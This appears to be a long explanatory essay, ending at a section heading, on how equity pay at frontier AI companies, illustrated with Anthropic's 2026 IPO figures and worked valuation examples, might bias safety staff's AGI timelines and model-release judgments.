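# Equity pay at frontier AI companies and what safety staff believe about AGI timelines

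## What employees of frontier AI companies own

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and all of them pay much of their employees' compensation in equity, a claim on the company's value rather than a fixed sum. Some employees work on safety, which means they study how the company's models might cause harm, measure how dangerous a model has become, or judge whether the company may release it. Journalists, officials and other researchers also ask them when very powerful AI will arrive. If the answer affects the price of their shares, they have a financial interest in a question on which others treat them as experts.

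A person's AI timeline is their estimate of when a milestone will be reached, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A timeline that attaches probabilities to dates, say 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2033, is better than a single year because it shows how sure the person is. Two people can agree on the 50% date and still differ widely about the next two years. They can also seem to disagree only because they mean different things by "AGI".

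Critics suspect that holding equity leads employees to expect AGI sooner. Whether it could have this effect depends first on what they own, how much of it they own, and when they can turn it into cash.

### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a set price, called the exercise price, however high the market price later goes. Suppose an engineer has options on 10,000 shares at $3 each, and the shares later trade at $83. The engineer can pay $30,000 for shares worth $830,000, a gain of $800,000 before tax. If the market price had dropped to $2 instead, the engineer would not have used the options and would have neither made nor lost money.

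An option's value responds more sharply to news when its exercise price is close to the share price. If the shares rise from $83 to $100, the gain on an option with a $3 exercise price goes from $80 to $97, an increase of about a fifth, which is roughly the same as for an ordinary share. The gain on an option with an $80 exercise price goes from $3 to $20. So an early employee whose options have a very low exercise price holds something close to ordinary shares, while a later employee may hold something far more volatile.

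A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually a period of service. The employee pays nothing for the share. An employee who receives 1,000 units in four equal yearly parts gets 250 shares a year. Those 250 shares are worth $20,750 before tax at $83 a share. At $40 they are still worth $10,000, whereas an option might be worth nothing at that price. Private companies often also require that the company go public or be sold before employees receive their shares. Tax authorities treat shares as income when they are delivered, so without this requirement employees could owe tax on shares they had no way to sell.

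For years, OpenAI gave its staff an unusual form of equity called profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits with a cap on the total payout. OpenAI had no profits, so in practice a unit was worth what an investor would pay for it. For example, if an employee held 1,000 units worth $100 each, with a hypothetical cap of ten times that value, a fivefold rise in the company's value would make the units worth $500,000. After a thirtyfold rise, the employee would have $1 million, while an ordinary shareholder with the same starting stake would have $3 million.

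### From grant to cash

Most of this equity becomes the employee's only as it vests, usually over several years of service. A common schedule at American start-ups lasts four years. Nothing vests until the end of the first year (the "cliff"), when a quarter does, and the rest vests monthly. Someone who leaves after 18 months keeps three-eighths of the grant and forfeits the remainder. Competition for AI researchers led OpenAI to cut the cliff from twelve months to six in 2025 and to drop it for new employees at the end of that year.

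Employees are supposed to keep vested equity when they leave, but until 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to cancel it if they refused to sign. Unvested equity ties employees more closely to the company, because they lose it if they are dismissed. A safety researcher halfway through a four-year grant therefore has reason to care about both the share price and staying on good terms with the company.

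Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no public market and the company can usually block a private sale. Employees commonly sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their equity to investors or back to the company. The company decides who may take part, how much each person may sell and how often offers are held. An employee with 10,000 vested shares worth $200 each and a selling limit of 20% could sell $400,000 worth and would still hold $1.6 million in company shares.

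An initial public offering (IPO) ends this dependence on the company's permission, though seldom immediately. The company sells shares to the public, and they begin trading on a stock exchange at a public price. Insiders then normally face a lock-up, which bars them from selling for some months so that heavy selling does not push the price down. SpaceX, the rocket company that took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, chose a lock-up that ends in stages. According to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, the first stage more than doubled the number of SpaceX shares in public trading, and another 12.9 billion were due for release by mid-2027.

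The same article reports that Anthropic considered requiring its rank-and-file employees to sell shares through 10b5-1 plans, named after a US securities rule. Under these plans, employees set the amounts and dates of their sales in advance, while they have no inside information, and the sales go ahead whatever they learn later. This would prevent employees who see a model's abilities before the public does from timing their sales around that knowledge, but they would still have a financial stake in their unsold shares.

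### OpenAI's capped profits and their end

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money and grant equity but capped the returns of investors and employees. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion. OpenAI reasoned that AGI might produce wealth on a scale no company had seen, and that the excess should serve the public. Employees held their share in this arrangement as profit participation units (PPUs).

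The cap matters for the question of bias because it reduced the part of the payoff that most depended on AGI. A ceiling of 100 times affects holders only in extreme outcomes, and the extreme outcome OpenAI's founders had in mind was the arrival of AGI. However, OpenAI reportedly agreed later to raise the ceiling by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a limit of 100 times into about 619 times after ten years.

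In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26% of the equity. Microsoft had about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that May that the company was moving to a normal capital structure in which everyone has stock. Ordinary shares with no limit on returns replaced PPUs. Employees who kept their equity through the change gained a claim on returns above the old cap, which would previously have gone to the nonprofit.

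OpenAI staff had several chances to sell their shares. Early in 2024 the venture firm Thrive Capital led a purchase of employees' equity that valued the company at about $86 billion. In November 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy about $1.5 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $157 billion. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, though OpenAI had authorised sales of about $10 billion. Many people who could have sold more evidently preferred to keep their shares. This is consistent with believing in the company's future, but also with wanting to put off tax. OpenAI held a further tender offer in August 2026.

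OpenAI was still private when Anthropic went public in November 2026. OpenAI's employees depend on tender offers to turn their equity into cash unless the company lists its shares.

### The figures from Anthropic's listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it reached the stock market first. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. Anthropic (2026) puts the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks bought under their option. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the listing was the largest ever even without those shares. It gave outsiders their first good look at what employees of a frontier AI company own.

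The counts come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Employees' options covered 1,774,342,693 shares at an average exercise price of $2.91, and there were 1,026,660,010 restricted stock units. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September. The other figures are calculated from these.

| | Shares | Value at $83 | Per employee |
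|---|---|---|---|
| Options, gross | 1.77 billion | $147.3 billion | $27.8 million |
| Restricted stock units | 1.03 billion | $85.2 billion | $16.1 million |
| Total, gross | 2.80 billion | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |
| Cost of exercising the options | | −$5.2 billion | −$1.0 million |
| Total after that cost | | $227.3 billion | $42.9 million |

Few employees hold close to the average of $43.9 million. Holdings are very unequal because early employees received their equity when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate by Hill, a private-markets investing firm, that 598 employees other than the founders each held at least $100 million. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 people held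 more than $10 million. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (Prokerala, 2026) puts the number with more than $1 million at about 5,100. If these estimates are roughly right, the median employee holds a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. However, the estimates come from a model, because the prospectus gives only totals.

More than a third of the total also depends on employees staying. EconoTimes notes that the restricted stock units in the count, worth $85.2 billion, had not met their service condition on the day of the listing. Some of the options may also be unvested. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so over four-fifths of its current staff had worked there for less than two years when the shares began to trade.

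Tax also reduces what employees keep. RSUs are taxed as ordinary income when the shares are delivered, and for a high earner in California the combined federal and state rate can exceed 50%. The cost of exercising options, at $2.91 a share, makes little difference.

Dividing by the current headcount may overstate what the average employee owns, because some of the options may belong to people who have left. Counting only options and unvested units understates it, because this leaves out shares that employees already own outright, for instance from options they exercised years ago. Nobody outside the company can say which error is larger.

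Reports of Anthropic's market value differ because they count different numbers of shares, which also affects estimates of the employees' stake. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, The Straits Times gives a value of about $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, and Cameron gives $1.27 trillion, which implies about 13 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) gives about $1.3 trillion, but adds that the fully diluted value, which includes shares that will exist only when employees exercise their options or their units vest, could be higher. Employees' options and units account for 2.8 billion of the five billion shares that separate the two counts. The smaller count must also omit some other block of shares, perhaps the non-voting stock that Anthropic's business partners hold. On the larger count, employees' options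 and units make up between 15% and 16% of the company.

A headline figure of $430 billion in gains for "staff" also needs careful reading. It uses the closing price on the first day of trading and includes the seven founders, whose stakes were worth about $20 billion each at the offer price. Some of the gain came before the listing, since private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

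Anthropic's lock-up was looser than most. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. An employee with $10 million of vested shares could have sold $1 million worth that first day. The remaining 55% stays locked up until after the second sale window opens. The founders sold shares in the offering itself, including about $280 million each by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, EconoTimes reports. That is roughly 1.4% of what each of them held.

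So most of the wealth still rises and falls with the share price, and the swings are large. The pool of options and units works out at about 528,000 shares per employee, so a $1 change in the price changes the value of the notional average holding by about half a million dollars. For someone whose holding was worth $10 million at the offer price, the same change is worth about $120,000. The shares closed $14 above the offer price on the first day and had fallen back to around $88 by 23 November.

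### Shares in larger companies

Stakes of the same size at different employers can carry different exposure, which is how much a person's wealth changes when a given event becomes more likely or the market comes to think it has. Google DeepMind staff receive stock units in its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta's AI researchers receive Meta's. Both Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Cameron observes that Anthropic is one of the few "pure-play" AI companies, with no other line of business to offset losses or dilute gains from AI.

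Shares in a company with other large businesses are less exposed to AI than shares in a company that does only AI. If news raised the value of every AI business by 50%, shares in the AI-only company would rise 50%. Shares in a larger company that gets a fifth of its value from AI would rise 10%, assuming the rest of its value didn't change. These numbers are invented, and the rest might well change, in either direction, if AGI were close. Alphabet's and Meta's shares also trade every day, so their employees can generally sell shares as they vest and put the money elsewhere, while OpenAI employees have to wait for the next tender offer.

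A large enough holding can outweigh this. In 2025 Meta offered a few AI researchers packages that press reports put at $100 million or more. With the invented numbers above, a person with $100 million in the diversified company gains $10 million from the news, while a person with $10 million in the pure AI company gains $5 million. A DeepMind researcher with Alphabet stock also has a small indirect stake in a competitor, Anthropic, because Google was among the firms that bought non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the listing.

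xAI's staff sit somewhere between. Since the merger, equity in their employer means equity in SpaceX, whose rockets and satellites have customers whatever happens to AI. The Straits Times put SpaceX's value at close to $1.95 trillion in November 2026.

### What safety staff hold

No frontier AI company publishes the pay of its safety staff as a group. Anthropic's award totals, for example, combine engineers, salespeople and safety researchers. Job advertisements give only partial figures. At the end of 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks from its models. OpenAI did not state the size of the equity, which may well be worth more than the salary, since the Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that stock-based pay at the company averaged around $1.5 million per employee.

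The stakes of two people with safety duties at Anthropic are public knowledge because they are founders. Chris Olah leads the company's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 and took charge of the company's policy on when a model is safe enough to train and release. Fore puts each founder's holdings at about $19.9 billion. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

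Everyone else's holdings have to be estimated from when they joined. Anthropic's founders made safety its stated purpose, so safety researchers were among its first hires, who have the cheapest options. A member of a safety team who joined in 2022 and kept most of their equity is very probably in the upper part of Hill's distribution. One who joined in the summer of 2026 may have vested almost nothing, and received their grant at a price that already reflected high expectations. Fellows on short placements, who do some of the published safety research, typically live on a stipend and hold no equity. Safety staff therefore range from people with no equity to people with billions of dollars' worth, and any effect equity has on them should be stronger among those who hold more.

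### The argument in four premises

The suspicion about equity and timelines can now take a form definite enough to test.

1. Safety staff hold large stakes in their employers.
2. Those stakes gain value when AGI looks near.
3. Financial stakes shift what people believe, or what they state in public.
4. Among safety staff, other influences neither swamp this shift nor correct it.

If all four hold, then safety staff believe in or state shorter timelines than the same people would if they had no equity.

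The first premise is well supported for long-serving staff at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI, but weaker for recent hires at every company. "Large" here has to mean large relative to the rest of a person's wealth, since $1 million in shares matters more to someone with no savings than to someone who has already sold $20 million's worth. The second premise is about markets, and the sums above cannot settle it, because a company's shares can be worth a great deal if it sells useful software, even when AGI plays little part in the price.

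The third premise covers two mechanisms, motivated reasoning and guarded speech. In motivated reasoning, a person reaches a conclusion partly because they want it to be true, usually without noticing, and would give the same answer under oath. In guarded speech, a person's belief stays the same and only what they are willing to say changes. Evidence for one mechanism is not evidence for the other, and a remedy for one may not affect the other.

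The fourth premise is the easiest to forget. Safety staff have reputations to protect among colleagues who keep track of forecasts, and many of them took the job because they feared the technology. Companies can also give power to people with no financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with authority to elect a majority of the board. These trustees can overrule an employee's judgment without changing what the employee believes.

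Selection makes the argument harder to test. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join a frontier AI company, stay there and keep their shares when they could sell them in a tender offer. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 because AGI seemed close, and who still thinks so, would have the same shares and timeline today even if the third premise were false.

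## How far the value of the shares depends on AGI arriving soon

The second premise, that safety staff's stakes gain value when AGI looks near, is only partly true, though critics and defenders of the AI companies seldom argue about it. A share in a frontier AI company can pay off in several ways, and one of the most important doesn't depend on AGI.

### Four sources of value

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from ordinary sales in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to an accounting rule that required the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors as its share price rose. Its cash flow over the same months was positive, at $3.9 billion. Third-quarter revenue then reached $16.8 billion, 45% more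 than in the second quarter.

AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the whole company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales, a high price for any company, but one that can be justified without AGI. If a mature software company has a 30% profit margin and investors pay 25 times its yearly profit, it is worth 7.5 times its yearly sales. At that multiple, a value of $1.5 trillion requires sales of $200 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales were $67 billion, and three more quarters of 45% quarterly growth would bring them just past $200 billion. Growth may well slow, and Anthropic's profit margin is nowhere near 30% yet. Still, someone who expects no AGI before 2040 could buy the shares at $83 without contradicting themselves.

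(Sales and AGI are not fully separate. If customers pay $200 billion a year for a company's models, those models are probably doing a good deal of cognitive work already.)

Shareholders gain again if AGI itself comes soon, because a system that can do most cognitive work has a far larger market than software has. When SpaceX, the owner of xAI, filed to go public in May 2026, it told investors that its businesses could compete for $28.5 trillion of spending, 93% of it in AI, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports. The whole US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. AI companies could hardly earn sums on that scale unless AI did much of the work that people now do for wages.

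AGI could also arrive soon but enrich another company's shareholders. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Mowshowitz reads the core of the company's plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI also depends on a partner. It told prospective investors that Microsoft supplies much of its financing and computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*.

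How much it matters which company builds AGI depends on how the profits are divided among AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* argues that no single company is likely to take the whole market, and that most big investors will own a piece of every large AI company. Those investors have less reason to worry about who builds AGI than an employee whose wealth is in one company's shares.

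The last source of value is other investors' belief that AGI is near, whether or not they are right. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, as Mowshowitz points out, so its shareholders can turn their shares into money only by selling them, at a price that depends on what buyers expect. Those expectations can change quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the price the company had set the evening before, and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Popular listings often jump on the first day, so the rise shouldn't be taken as a measure of belief in AGI, but the business can't have changed by a third overnight. Anyone who sold at the open keeps the gain even if AI progress stops next year.

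### A worked example

An invented company makes it easier to see how these sources combine. One of its shares will be worth $200 if AGI comes by the end of 2029, $90 if it comes later, and $20 if AI progress stalls. All three values are in today's money. Investors give these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the expected value of a share is

0.3 × $200 + 0.4 × $90 + 0.3 × $20 = $102.

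If good news about AI moves 0.1 of probability from the stall to early AGI, the value of a share rises by 0.1 × ($200 − $20) = $18, from $102 to $120. An employee who held $5 million of shares before the news, or about 49,000 shares, gains about $0.88 million.

The news made AGI both earlier and more likely to arrive at all, and much of the gain comes from the second change. If the 0.1 of probability comes out of "later" instead, so that only the date changes, the share gains 0.1 × ($200 − $90) = $11, or about $0.54 million on the same holding. The employee still profits from an earlier date, but by less than two-thirds as much, so a good deal of what people call a stake in short timelines depends on whether AGI arrives at all.

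The $200 figure also depends on who builds AGI. It could be the average of two equally likely cases, $350 if this company leads and $50 if a rival does. An employee who is sure that a rival will win would then expect a share to be worth $50 if AGI arrives by 2029 and $90 if it arrives later, so they would lose money from early AGI. With these numbers, an earlier date helps shareholders only if the company has more than about a 13% chance of leading. Staff at a company that is falling behind may have a financial reason to hope for long timelines, because these leave time to catch up.

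### The market's belief and the employee's

Only the beliefs of people who buy and sell the shares can move the price, so nothing in the example depends on what the employee thinks. If a safety researcher becomes convinced that AGI is a year away, the share still trades at $102.

How much a researcher thinks the shares are worth depends on their own beliefs. Someone who gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 values each share at $120 and their holding at $5.9 million. A sceptical colleague with the same holding, who gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, values each share at $66 and the holding at $3.2 million. Either of them can sell for $5 million, so at the next tender offer the sceptic should sell and the optimist should hold, which would leave more of the shares with optimists.

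So the two mechanisms behind the suspicion of bias run on different fuel. Motivated reasoning would have to work through the pleasure of feeling rich, or the pain of doubting that one is, since a private belief earns the believer nothing. Guarded speech has a real payoff, but for most employees it is tiny. Adding one cent to Anthropic's share price means adding about $180 million to the company's value. An employee with $5 million of shares at the offer price would gain roughly $600 from that cent. A founder with nearly $20 billion would gain about $2.4 million, and investors also listen more closely to founders. If anyone talks up AGI in order to move the price, it makes most sense for the people at the top. (The calculation leaves out a subtler motive, the wish to please a manager who cares about the price.)

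*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats financial markets as a reflection of what the public expects. It predicts that if investors came to expect AGI, shares in companies that make or benefit from AI would rise sharply, and that interest rates might rise too. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay more interest to attract savings.

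*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives a more detailed prediction of how markets should behave if investors expect AGI soon. Owners of AGI, and businesses whose products AGI makes more useful, should gain value. Companies that AGI can replace should lose value, especially those that depend on a well-trained workforce for their worth. Interest rates should be high whether investors expect AGI to turn out well or badly, because people who expect a disaster don't save much either. The paper used these predictions to argue that investors in 2023 gave AGI little chance of arriving by 2043.

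AI share prices have climbed enormously since then, but strong sales alone can produce that. The pattern also includes a rise in long-term interest rates, and a boom in AI shares without one would fit strong software sales better than the imminent arrival of AGI. Higher rates would also reduce the shareholders' gain. $200 due in three years is worth $183 today at an interest rate of 3% a year, but only $132 at 15%.

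### Adding a pause and a catastrophe

Safety staff also think a great deal about two outcomes beyond the three above. Governments might stop the development of frontier models just as AGI comes within reach, or AGI might arrive and cause a catastrophe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors about both kinds of danger in its prospectus, which covers "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility of nationalisation. Nolan also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

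We assume that a share is worth $40 after a forced pause and nothing after a catastrophe. Both outcomes occur only if AGI comes within reach by 2029, which still has a probability of 0.3. The table shows how the expected value and the two shifts change for an employee with the same 49,000 shares.

| If AGI is within reach by 2029 | Average value in that case | Expected value of a share | Move 0.1 from "stall" to "by 2029" | Move 0.1 from "later" to "by 2029" |
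|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause or catastrophe | $200 | $102 | +$18 (+$0.88 million) | +$11 (+$0.54 million) |
| 25% pause, 15% catastrophe | $130 | $81 | +$11 (+$0.54 million) | +$4 (+$0.20 million) |
| 40% pause, 30% catastrophe | $76 | $64.80 | +$5.60 (+$0.27 million) | −$1.40 (−$0.07 million) |

An employee with the beliefs in the bottom row gains nothing if AGI arrives earlier. If AGI has to come, they would rather it came later, both because of their fears and for the sake of their shares. The premise therefore holds best for people who think AGI will go fairly well, and many safety staff don't think that.

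A buyer choosing between shares and cash can ignore the catastrophe column, because cash would also be worth nothing after the end of the world. In the middle row, catastrophe has an overall probability of 4.5%. Leaving it out and rescaling the other probabilities raises the price a buyer should pay from $81 to about $85. The answer to the question in the title of Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* is that traders mostly don't. Investors can therefore grow more confident that AGI is near and barely mark the shares down for the danger, even if they all agree about it.

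A pause is different because cash would keep its value. It might also be worse for some companies than the $40 figure implies. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and Mills reports that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company barred from training new models could still sell its existing ones, but it would have to keep paying for machines it had meant to use for the new ones.

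### What money is worth after AGI

The discussion so far has assumed that a dollar will be worth as much after AGI as it is today. OpenAI warned its investors in 2019 that this might be wrong, advising them to think of their investment as something like a donation because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Money may matter less if AI makes most goods and services very cheap, because a person with $10 million may then live much like a person with $5 million, or like one with only a public income. Governments may also tax or take over the companies that profit most. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that a public fund should receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. If such a law took effect only once AGI had arrived, each existing share in the invented company would be worth $100 instead of $200 in the early-AGI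 case. Moving 0.1 of probability from later to early AGI would then add $1 to the share's expected value instead of $11.

On the opposite view, once AI can do nearly all cognitive work, people may have little to sell but what they already own, while land, influence over governments and the labour of AI systems will stay scarce however much AI produces. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth helps determine how much AI labour it controls later. Households that expect this save far more today to get ahead of the others. Because they all do it, nobody's relative share changes, and the main result is that interest rates rise well before the technology exists. The more strongly wealth determines who gets the AI labour, the higher rates go. An employee with shares in a leading AI company is in a better position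 than the model's households, because the shares may grow much faster than other people's savings.

In a related model, presented in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), fear of AGI can push AI share prices up. Investors in the model fear that a sudden AI-driven boom will leave them with less to spend while the owners of AI grow rich. They can't buy into private AI ventures, so they buy publicly traded AI stocks as insurance. They pay more for these stocks than the expected profits alone would justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, set up a loop of AI agents that generated everything in the paper except the preface. How much of today's prices the insurance motive accounts for is an open question, but the model undermines the assumption that frightening forecasts must cost shareholders money.

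Employees need this insurance more than most people. In June 2026, when OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Sam Altman named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three big goals, according to Fortune (2026). Such a system could do the jobs of many people who own OpenAI equity. A researcher who earns a salary of $1 million and expects ten more years of it would lose $7 million in pay if AGI ended the job after three. If the share price rose from $102 to $200, shares worth $5 million would gain only $4.8 million. Before tax and interest, this researcher would need about $7.3 million of shares to break even. Many long-serving Anthropic employees have more than that, but a recent hire with a small grant may lose more from AGI than they gain.

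In the worked example, the effect of AGI's timing on the value of the shares depends on how much a dollar is worth after early AGI, compared with a dollar in the other outcomes. If it is worth 45 cents, the $200 from early AGI counts the same as the $90 from later AGI, and the employee has no financial reason to care which happens. If it is worth twice as much, the $200 counts as $400, and moving 0.1 of probability from later to early AGI adds $31 instead of $11. Nobody can say with confidence where in that range the true figure lies. But an employee who turns down a tender offer because AGI is near is betting that money will still matter afterwards. Someone who expected it not to would sell now and spend the proceeds, or give them away while donations could still make a difference.

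### Caps, regulation and cashing out

Suppose the invented company in the worked example caps the payout at $120 a share, a much tighter profit cap than OpenAI's old one. The payouts for later AGI and a stall stay the same, but the payout for early AGI falls from $200 to $120. The expected value falls from $102 to $78, and moving 0.1 of probability from later to early AGI now adds only $3.

The public benefit status described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a softer limit. The company's directors could lawfully give up a great deal of profit if they thought AGI had become dangerous, and Axios suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because of this. The effect on price depends on how likely buyers think the directors are to do so, and buyers in November 2026 did not seem very worried.

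The belief that AGI is near *and dangerous* has a more uncertain effect on the share price. It gives politicians a reason to restrict the companies, which should lower the price. Yet Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Critics call such statements "doom marketing", a way to advertise a product by calling it too powerful. They may be right about the effect, if not the motive, because a customer who hears that a model is frighteningly capable may want to buy it. The condition that everyone slow down together also matters to shareholders, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, whereas the leader keeps its lead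 if the whole industry slows down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not do most of this on its own.

Selling ends all of these effects for the shares sold. If the employee with $5 million of the invented company's shares sells half at $102, they gain $0.44 million from the same good news about early AGI instead of $0.88 million. If they sell everything and put the money in government bonds, they gain nothing from the news. Putting the money in stock market funds leaves some exposure, because large AI companies make up part of the market.

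### A stake in calling the models safe

Critics who object to safety staff holding equity are usually worried about release decisions rather than timelines. If the employees who judge whether a new model is safe enough to release say no, the company may have to delay a product, and those employees' own shares may fall in price.

The financial stake in a safety verdict is simpler than the one in timelines, because it doesn't depend on when AGI comes, who builds it or what money is worth afterwards. A researcher's public forecast is unlikely to move the share price, but a verdict that holds back the company's most important model for six months might lower it by 10%, which would cost someone with $5 million of shares $500,000.

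Shareholders do have reasons to want honest verdicts. A disaster could ruin the company, and even another company's disaster could hurt it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the latter among its risks. But a share can't fall below zero, and the harm from an accident can far exceed what the company is worth. Imagine that releasing a model will raise the share price from $102 to $112 if all goes well, with a 2% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The expected value of a share after release is 0.98 × $112, or about $110, so shareholders should favour it. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the expected gain is about $114 billion. If the disaster would cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, the expected harm is $200 billion, so the release is bad on balance even though it is good for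 every shareholder. Insurance would not solve this problem, since Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan.

OpenAI has a rule meant for this situation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company, notes that the terms of OpenAI's restructuring require it to consider only its mission when making decisions about safety and security. The rule does not change the shareholdings of the people who advise the company.

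The two stakes should also bias people differently, with a stake in early AGI favouring early dates and a stake in release favouring the conclusion that the models are safe. According to Ortutay, Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. The early date is what a stake in early AGI would produce, but the alarm is the opposite of what a stake in release would produce.

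Equity can bias the same forecast in opposite directions. An evaluator who wants to approve a model has a reason to think that dangerous abilities are still some years off, since a model far from having them needs fewer precautions. But the evaluator's shares are worth more if investors expect those abilities soon. If a survey found that equity holders and outsiders gave similar dates, it could mean that equity has no effect on forecasts or that it has two effects that cancel out.

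## Whether financial stakes change what people believe: evidence from other fields

Nobody has randomly given half of a group of researchers shares in an AI company and then asked all of them when AGI will arrive. Economists and psychologists have run similar experiments with wheat prices and lawsuits, and others have studied drug trials, the housing bubble and the retirement savings of ordinary employees. Their work is the best available test of the third premise, that financial stakes change what people believe or what they say in public. How much of it applies to AGI depends on how stakes and forecasts become correlated.

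### Four routes from a stake to a forecast

Motivated reasoning changes the belief itself. For example, a researcher with $5 million of shares might readily accept a striking benchmark result because it points to early AGI, but look for flaws in a disappointing one. Motivated reasoning is harder to identify when a researcher tries out a much stronger unreleased model in the same month that a large block of their shares vests, and then moves their date for AGI two years earlier. The model is a good reason to change their mind, but an outsider can't tell whether it justifies a shift of two years or only one, and the researcher may not know either.

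People can guard what they say without lying. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 can truthfully tell a journalist either that it might be two years away or that it probably isn't. A shareholder has a reason to prefer the first answer, and this slant is hard to detect because both answers are true.

Selection, in which people who already expect AGI soon join and stay, can look like persuasion. Suppose ten sceptics join a company in 2022. Four come to expect AGI soon and stay, and six leave. A visitor in 2026 meets the four, who all say the job changed their minds, and concludes that working there converts sceptics, without hearing the different account that the six who left would have given.

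Financial stakes can affect beliefs by influencing what people work on, and therefore what evidence they see. An employee who builds coding agents because they sell sees very fast progress, and hears much less about robotics or how slowly hospitals adopt new software. The employee may reason soundly from this evidence and still predict AGI too early. Whether this counts as bias is debatable, because the employee knows more than an outsider if coding ability determines when AGI arrives, but less if the slower fields do. The link to equity is also weak, since a colleague with a salary and no shares would work on the same things.

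The routes can in principle be distinguished because they imply different outcomes when circumstances change. The table uses the example of an employee who states an early date for AGI.

| Route | Anonymous forecast with a prize for accuracy | After selling all their shares | Forecast from before they joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Still early | Moves later, perhaps slowly | Later than now |
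| Guarded speech | Later than the public statement | Public statement may change, belief doesn't | Same as the private belief now |
| Selection | Still early | No change | Already early |
| Attention | Still early | No change while the job stays the same | Later than now |

### Predicting a price while hoping it will rise

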